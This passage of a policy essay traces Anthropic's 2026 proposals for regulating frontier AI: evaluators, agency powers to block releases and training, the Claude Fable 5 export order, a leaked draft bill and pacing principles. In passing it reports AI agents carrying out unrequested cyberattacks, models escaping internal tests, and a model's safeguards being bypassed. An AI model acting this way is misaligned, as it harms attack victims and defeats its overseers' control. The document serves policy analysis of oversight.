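Developers would test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up or worsen the other three. They would publish their safety rules, a report on each significant new model, and an overall risk report at least every six months. They would also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Anthropic had tried to get the same deadline into SB 1047 but failed.

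Each developer would regularly hire at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, get access to the developer's most capable models, and publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's view of the risks. Anthropic warned that developers might shop around for a lenient evaluator. It suggested that the government could license or rate evaluators and assign good ones at random, and that a government agency might eventually do the evaluations itself.

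Anthropic then described how an agency could get the authority to block or deter unsafe models. The agency could act on any of four violations:

- The developer had not completed or published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that its models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

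The agency could fine the developer or ban it from deploying further covered models until it had corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict the use of models already deployed.

None of these remedies would let the agency stop a training run, although Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk in the same document includes risks from developing and storing a model. The danger from automated research also arises largely inside the company. The agency could perhaps have restricted internal use, because Anthropic used "deployment" for that too, but the framework does not make this explicit.

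The proposal was also less strict than the comparison with the FAA suggests. An aircraft manufacturer needs a certificate before its design can carry passengers, but Anthropic did not clearly require an evaluator to approve a model, or even finish testing it, before release. Evaluators would review the developer's periodic risk reports, and the violation for actual danger applies to models "as deployed". The agency would therefore mostly correct past releases and hold up later ones.

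Anthropic offered three optional limits on the agency, which legislators could combine. The first would require the agency to sue for any remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, it could impose a temporary remedy, subject to a court's later approval. The second would let the agency act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. The third would require the agency to treat equally capable models equally and would give developers a fast appeal.

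Barring the agency from using its own assessment would make it harder for the agency to invent a danger to punish a company it disliked. But it would also make the agency dependent on the evaluator's work. If an intelligence service discovered a danger that the evaluator had missed, the agency could act only by showing a fault in the reports or in the evaluator's independence, qualifications, time or access.

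Anthropic opposed preempting state laws unless Congress passed a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, it said, federal law should displace only state rules on the same narrow functions, and compliance with federal law should not shield a developer from liability under state law.

### The export-control order

On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched days earlier. The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Wheatley (2026) reported in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* that the company could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

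The Commerce Department issued the order as an "is informed" letter, which is used to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the department relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies. American law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, so in practice the department could use its power over foreign trade to get a product withdrawn. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, described the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

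The government's account came mostly from David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, who said that the White House had asked Amodei to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it and that Amodei had declined. According to Wheatley, The Wall Street Journal reported that the alarm began with Amazon, whose chief executive told officials that its researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and obtained information useful for cyberattacks.

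Anthropic said the order resulted from a "misunderstanding". It said the weakness was narrow and officials had described it only verbally, without detailed written evidence. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

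The dispute lasted 18 days. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported.

Anthropic's objection to the procedure fits its framework. The government had acted against one company on its own view of the risk, without a published finding from an independent evaluator or a court's approval. Anthropic had recommended protections against all of this before the order, so it did not invent the principle to save its models. It also had reason to fear arbitrary power, because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk and a judge had suspended that decision in March, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*.

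The framework gives less support to Anthropic's position on the substance. An evaluator deciding whether a model was safe as deployed would need to weigh evidence that outsiders can defeat its safeguards. The framework also allowed a government to act first and go to court afterwards if catastrophe was imminent, and it left the court requirement optional. Whether Fable 5 would have met the test of imminent catastrophe depends on how serious the weakness was, which the two sides disputed. If Sacks was right that Amodei refused a request to withdraw the model, the episode shows why a government would want a power that does not depend on a developer's consent.

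LawAI, a legal research group, called the result of the order a "de facto licensing regime" and argued that Congress urgently needed to replace it with a proper statute. It declined to judge whether the order was wise. Two members of Congress were already working on such a statute.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would preempt state AI laws. Lori Trahan eventually agreed, motivated by the cyber abilities of Mythos, according to LawAI. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, written after a full reading of their 269-page discussion draft, called it probably the best-drafted federal AI bill to date. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require outside evaluation of frontier models, let the government stop the deployment of risky ones, and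 preempt some state laws.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could stop the release or use of a model only by showing a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

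Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. A developer could pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

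The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). The court would also have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. The table compares these terms with Anthropic's June recommendations.

| | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
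|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Must certify their independence; licensing, ratings and random assignment suggested | Register and certify themselves; no standards or licences |
| Grounds for blocking a model | Missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Imminent risk above the damage or casualty threshold |
| Who decides | The agency or, as an option, a court | A federal court |
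| State laws | Displaced only by a federal regime at least as strong as the framework | Laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports displaced; no state suspensions over catastrophic risk |
| Later adjustment | Annual review of coverage; agency rules could keep guidance current | Commerce could not set standards for evaluators or for safe models |

Hashim found Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act on evaluators and because it made models harder to block, but better on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Both bills would override laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act and leave child safety laws in place, but only Anthropic's would also stop states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

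### A serious risk that is not imminent

Suppose a developer has released a model, and an independent evaluator concludes that the model gives criminals substantial help in attacking electricity networks, even with its safeguards working. The evaluator estimates a 5% chance of an attack causing $10 billion of damage within two years, which makes the expected loss $500 million. The evaluator knows of no attack in preparation.

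Under the June framework, the evaluator's finding of significant risk would itself count as a violation. The agency could fine the developer and stop it from deploying further covered models until it fixed the problem. The agency could also restrict the existing model if it judged the case extreme enough. If legislators chose the court option, the agency would have to sue first, but it would not have to show that an attack was about to happen.

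Under the October draft, the possible damage is ten times the threshold, but the risk would probably not count as imminent. The evaluator would not have to alert the department within 72 hours. The department could argue that an attack might come any day while the model was on sale, but the court would not have to defer to that argument. If the court disagreed, the model would stay in use, and a state could not step in. The developer would still face liability if an attack occurred.

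For a risk of this kind, the draft therefore returns to Anthropic's July 2024 position. On this point, the draft is narrower than the final version of SB 1047, which Anthropic had cautiously accepted and which allowed a court order without an imminent threat.

### Criticism and Anthropic's response

The draft angered people who usually wanted the same laws as Anthropic. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the bill made him "viscerally angry". He objected that it directed courts to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. He also thought the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a developer than it is under existing law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators without licences would compete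 to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits, the problem Anthropic had called "evaluator shopping" in June.

Nat Purser of AVERI, another critic whom Hashim quoted, said that a federal law that displaces many state laws should at least be able to evolve. This objection is especially hard for Anthropic to answer because Amodei had himself warned against rigid rules, and only Congress could have changed the rules in the draft.

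Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the text put the framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices that wanted to see it as a bill, and that it left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced and disputed his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wanted courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over workplace hazards, but thought such a large power needed protection against abuse. Mowshowitz answered that a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. Anthropic's framework had included that option for imminent risks.

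Cimino also said the draft took its risk threshold from California law. That explains the figures, but not the requirement that the danger be imminent. The framework's definition of catastrophic risk, which Anthropic modelled on SB 53, requires only a "foreseeable and material" risk. SB 53 also uses its definition mainly to set what developers must assess and report, and a threshold that works for reporting may be too high for deciding when a government can intervene. Bot Mutiny noted that AI agents had hacked or probed several websites that summer, but that none of the reported incidents appeared to have caused damage on the scale the bill required.

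It is less clear whether the draft would have prevented another order like the one against Fable 5. Cimino said that the draft did not replace export controls or other national security powers, but Politico's account of the clause barring other agencies from suspending a model suggests that it would have prevented such an order. A court might have had to settle the question.

Anthropic promised to revise the bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company considered its preemption wording "not precise enough". Cimino said that a new version would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He conceded that the bar for blocking a release could not be so high that the government never used the power. He was also open to reconsidering the thresholds,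 but he did not commit to a specific change to either.

Bullock later wrote that Anthropic's leaders had always been good at saying sensible things about frontier AI legislation, but that it was time to judge the company by its actions. Amodei responded on 7 December with a long post, which 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) reported. He said he had not read the October text because it was not part of a serious attempt to pass a bill. For a serious attempt, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks talking to legislators in Washington. In 2024, by contrast, he had sketched several alternative designs for SB 1047 and written most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments.

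Amodei accepted responsibility for two mistakes. His team had packaged the provisions so that they looked like a complete bill and had made the preemption clause too broad. He said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also said that since SB 53 became law, the company had promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. The October draft could have displaced much of what such bills would achieve.

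The post also drew complaints of the opposite kind. Some users asked why the head of a private AI company was helping to write the law, and suspected that Anthropic wanted to burden developers of open-source models, which compete with its own.

Amodei's account is hard to reconcile with what the company said when the draft leaked. A spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the framework's proposals and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". If Amodei never read the draft, it is weak evidence of his own views but still good evidence of what Anthropic's representatives were willing to offer Congress.

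## Asking for power over training, September to December 2026

Anthropic's June framework gave the government no way to stop a training run. In September 2026, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. On 30 November, he asked for the government to have the power to block training and internal use as well as releases. The company's much narrower draft bill had leaked only six weeks earlier.

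### The September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies had to make their models more capable at a slower pace. Two developments had convinced him. AI models were speeding up the building of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. He granted that the incident did little damage but feared that more capable agents with the same faults could cause a catastrophe within 6 to 12 months.

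Both dangers can arise before a model goes on sale. Companies use their newest models in their own research, and that summer models from several developers escaped from internal tests (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in slowing AI development, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought the models were good enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

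Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step alone and called on governments to require it of other companies. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei wrote that some of these agreements would need government support for legal reasons, presumably because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, though compliance would be hard to verify.

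The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours, as did Elon Musk, but Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) similarly distinguished pacing, which means choosing a speed, from a pause, which stops progress and then has to restart it, perhaps from a worse position. But Leicht complained that "no one knows what that means" in practice, and warned that policymakers would resort to a flawed version if nobody worked out a better one. Amodei published a first outline twelve days later.

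### The power to block training

In the November sequel, Amodei set out five principles for legislation, less than two weeks after Anthropic went public and just after Democrats won both houses of Congress. He intended the principles for federal, state and foreign laws governing companies at or near the frontier.

Under the first principle, a company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would publicly disclose serious incidents and share the sensitive details with evaluators or regulators. Earlier laws had concentrated on released models, whereas Amodei's proposal would apply from the start of training. At that point a company can only forecast the model's capabilities, but it can already show whether its security is good enough to protect the finished model.

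The second principle contains the new power. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government could then "block both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public", according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). It could therefore stop a developer from releasing a model to customers, using it internally, or training it at all.

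Amodei attached one condition, "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In American practice, such a process usually means that an agency acts under published rules, gives its reasons, hears the company's side and can face review in court. The Commerce Department's order against Claude Fable 5 in June had few of these features. Even with such a process, an agency could decide instead of a judge, and it would not have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, which the October draft required. A 5% chance of a $10 billion attack would probably not have met the October draft's standard, but an agency might well call it unacceptable.

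The passage leaves legislators to settle three large matters, one of which is who would decide when a pause is warranted. Johnson reported that Amodei suggested a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which new legislation could empower to make that decision. The suggestion identifies a possible agency more than it explains how that agency would work, and a state that passed its own law would need its own agency.

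Legislators would also have to decide what evidence is enough. "Unacceptable" could cover a small chance of an enormous disaster or only a likely one, and either the government or the developer could bear the burden of proof. These choices matter more for training than for release because there is no model to test before a run, so the evidence would consist of forecasts, results from earlier models and inspections of the company's security. The government might seldom be able to prove danger from such evidence, but if developers had to prove safety instead, they might seldom be able to start training.

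It is also unclear whether the power would apply to a training run already under way. "Internal frontier training" could cover such a run, but the only assessment tied to training happens at the start, and a dangerous ability might appear halfway through. Stopping at that point would not necessarily waste the work, because developers save copies of a model during training. But those copies would still be worth stealing, so an order to stop would have to cover how the company stored and used them.

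Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, called the plan "close to a license to train" and the most far-reaching idea in the essay. Strictly, a licence requires advance permission, but under the second principle a developer could go ahead unless the government objected. The difference would be smaller if the agency routinely reviewed each assessment before the training run began.

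Critics who wanted stricter rules accepted the power but doubted that a good process could remove the need for judgement calls. The forecasting group AI Futures Project published its response in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thought the state of the science of risk assessment made disputed decisions practically unavoidable, but still preferred them to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

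The third principle, embedded evaluators, would make the power easier to use. An agency cannot stop a dangerous run it doesn't know about. Evaluators working inside a company could see a run in progress and check that safeguards operate as the company describes.

### The waiting period and the pace of the industry

Amodei's fourth principle deals with recursive self-improvement, which he described as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data or to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other end, which he called full recursive self-improvement, models would build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. He wrote that AI cannot yet do this but might soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it.

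As a compromise between the extremes, he proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. If a company finished such a model on 1 March, its researchers would have to use the old one for capability work until 30 April, or 30 May under the longer period. Testers would have that time to find faults before the new model could affect its successor.

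Under the rule, the company could still train another model in the meantime, as long as the newest one did not help. The rule's effect would also depend heavily on the meaning of "significantly greater". A company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to qualify, unless the law measured the total improvement since the last model that had completed a wait.

The agency's discretion is perhaps the strongest part of this proposal. Sixty days may be too short when testers have found something alarming, and an agency that could extend the wait to a year could slow AI research without forbidding any particular training run. Its discretion would also give it great influence over a company's commercial prospects, so the demand for a clear process applies here too.

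The fifth principle concerns the speed of the whole industry. In September, Amodei had suggested either limiting the computing that companies use for AI research and development or blocking the training and deployment of models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. In November he remained open to both but was more enthusiastic about thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer, while a limit on computing slows all developers regardless of how careful they are.

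An agency running the fifth principle would have to match safeguards to thresholds, which Anthropic itself had given up trying to do in advance.

### State laws and liability

On preemption, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further "in most areas" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This clearly breaks from the preemption clause in the October draft, though "primarily" and "most" still leave room for some preemption. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed and would allow only the narrowest preemption on frontier safety, but more on ordinary matters such as content labelling and deepfakes.

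Amodei also wanted to leave existing liability intact. A company that failed to take reasonable care would pay for the resulting harm in proportion to its fault, even if it had complied with a safety law. But he rejected the view that "liability is enough alone to ensure safety" and treated it as a supplement to a government power to prevent a developer from building a model. This was a change from 2024, when Anthropic wanted California to rely mainly on liability.

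### Why Amodei still rejects a general pause

Supporting a power to stop one dangerous training run is compatible with opposing a halt to all of them. Amodei opposed a halt because he feared that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, because people would lose the benefits of AI, and because he believed that developers can build it safely. He added that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop".

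To keep China from catching up during a slowdown, he proposed blocking its access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and foreign data centres. American companies would also have to protect their model weights and research secrets and crack down on distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Lifland disagreed about how much time safety requires. He thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China was far too short for that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race.

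Amodei's own figures partly support this objection. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but by his account American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A domestic slowdown could use up the whole lead before providing that much time. His plan therefore needs either export controls that lengthen the lead or an agreement with China, which he placed last among his three steps in September and wrote little about in November. Lifland's plan depends even more on such an agreement, and a pause that failed to produce one would use up part of the lead for little benefit.

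### What Anthropic did on its own

Amodei announced several voluntary measures with the November essay, which he described as experiments and not permanent commitments:

- Anthropic gave embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to an employee's.
- It delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, from November until at least January. It wanted time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.
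- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model to make future ones more capable. Safety and security work was exempt.
- It put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it had improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests.

According to Parekh, the company had also moved dozens of engineers and researchers from its main capability teams to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

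Some news coverage did not clearly distinguish the delay in training from the hold on releases. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) put the release in the headline, whereas *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) focused on the delay. The hold keeps customers from misusing a finished model, while the delay gives Anthropic time to prepare for the dangers of one that does not yet exist. Anthropic also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

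Amodei said that no security incident or suspicion of one had prompted the training delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. He called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors do not seem to have expected a serious loss.

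None of these measures binds anyone else, and Anthropic can end them at any time. Amodei accepted these limits, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies" as a complete solution, because one company's defection could endanger the public. The 14-day wait, for example, is less than a quarter of the shortest period he proposed for the law. This may be because waiting longer on its own would make Anthropic lose ground to competitors, while a rule that applied to every company would not.

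### How much time the measures would buy

Lifland's group estimated the delays with a model of AI progress, using two milestones. The first is an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research. The second, which comes later, is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The figures are medians from wide ranges.

| Measure | Assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
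| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | In force from January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model | About 2 months to automated AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automated white-collar work |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Kept up throughout the period of rapid AI progress | About 2 weeks; about 4 weeks |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

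The pretraining delay has little effect, probably because research continues during it. When the run starts in January, Anthropic will be able to use methods improved by six more weeks of research. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the delay's effect. During a waiting period, a company loses only the advantage of working with its newest model instead of the previous one, but this happens with each generation, and the advantage matters more as models take over more of the research.

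The first row's assumptions favor the proposal, as Lifland acknowledged. Congress is unlikely to pass such a law by January 2027, and Amodei would apply the wait only to significantly stronger models. The estimates also measure only how long a milestone is postponed. Anthropic delayed pretraining to improve security and alignment, and a six-week delay could be worthwhile for those purposes even if it postponed dangerous capabilities by only three days. But if the aim is to gain the year or two that Amodei wrote about in September, even the legal wait would provide only a few months unless the agency extended it.

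Lifland would prefer to cap the computation that companies use for AI research and development. The main advantage is that an agency could enforce a cap without deciding whether a particular model is dangerous. It would measure computation, which is easier than judging the quality of a company's safety argument. Anthropic's trouble judging Claude Opus 4.6 in February supports the case for a cap.

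A cap also has weaknesses. Better algorithms would let companies achieve more with the same computation, so the agency would have to keep lowering it. Inspectors would also have to distinguish capability research from safety work and from serving customers, and companies would have an incentive to mislabel capability research as one of the other two. But it is probably easier to settle how computation is being used than whether an untrained model will be safe. A legislature could rely mainly on a cap and reserve the power to block individual models for cases with strong evidence of danger.

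### Weak penalties and regulatory capture

The political scientist Dave Karpf objected that monitoring without penalties is weak. His objection applies to embedded evaluators on their own, since a company that ignores a critical report may suffer only embarrassment. Amodei can answer that the government would be able to block the company's next release or training run, which could cost the company far more than any fine in SB 53. But such a severe sanction is hard to use against a company that merely obstructs its evaluators or files a careless assessment. A law based on the November principles would therefore also need fines, like those in the June framework.

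David Sacks made the opposite complaint and called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) also asked who would benefit most from the proposed rules. The suspicion is reasonable. A company with Anthropic's revenue can afford testing, security and embedded evaluators more easily than a new competitor trying to reach the frontier. Tighter controls on chips and distillation would also hold back Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic.

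Amodei replies that the rules would apply only at or near the frontier, so most smaller companies would be exempt. He adds that the waiting period would most burden the company with the strongest model, which in late 2026 was often Anthropic. He also argues that a company seeking protection would usually want one weak federal law and a shield from lawsuits, whereas he asked for stricter state laws and no reduction in liability. These replies are persuasive about the principles, but a bill's details could undo them, and Anthropic's October draft had already departed far from its stated position.

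Amodei addressed that doubt on 7 December. He promised that Anthropic would support all five principles, with federal law mainly as a floor, and said that this would become clear very soon, 凤凰网 reported. He expected the coming months to be busy for AI legislation and said he would be deeply involved. A federal law would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto anything Congress passed.
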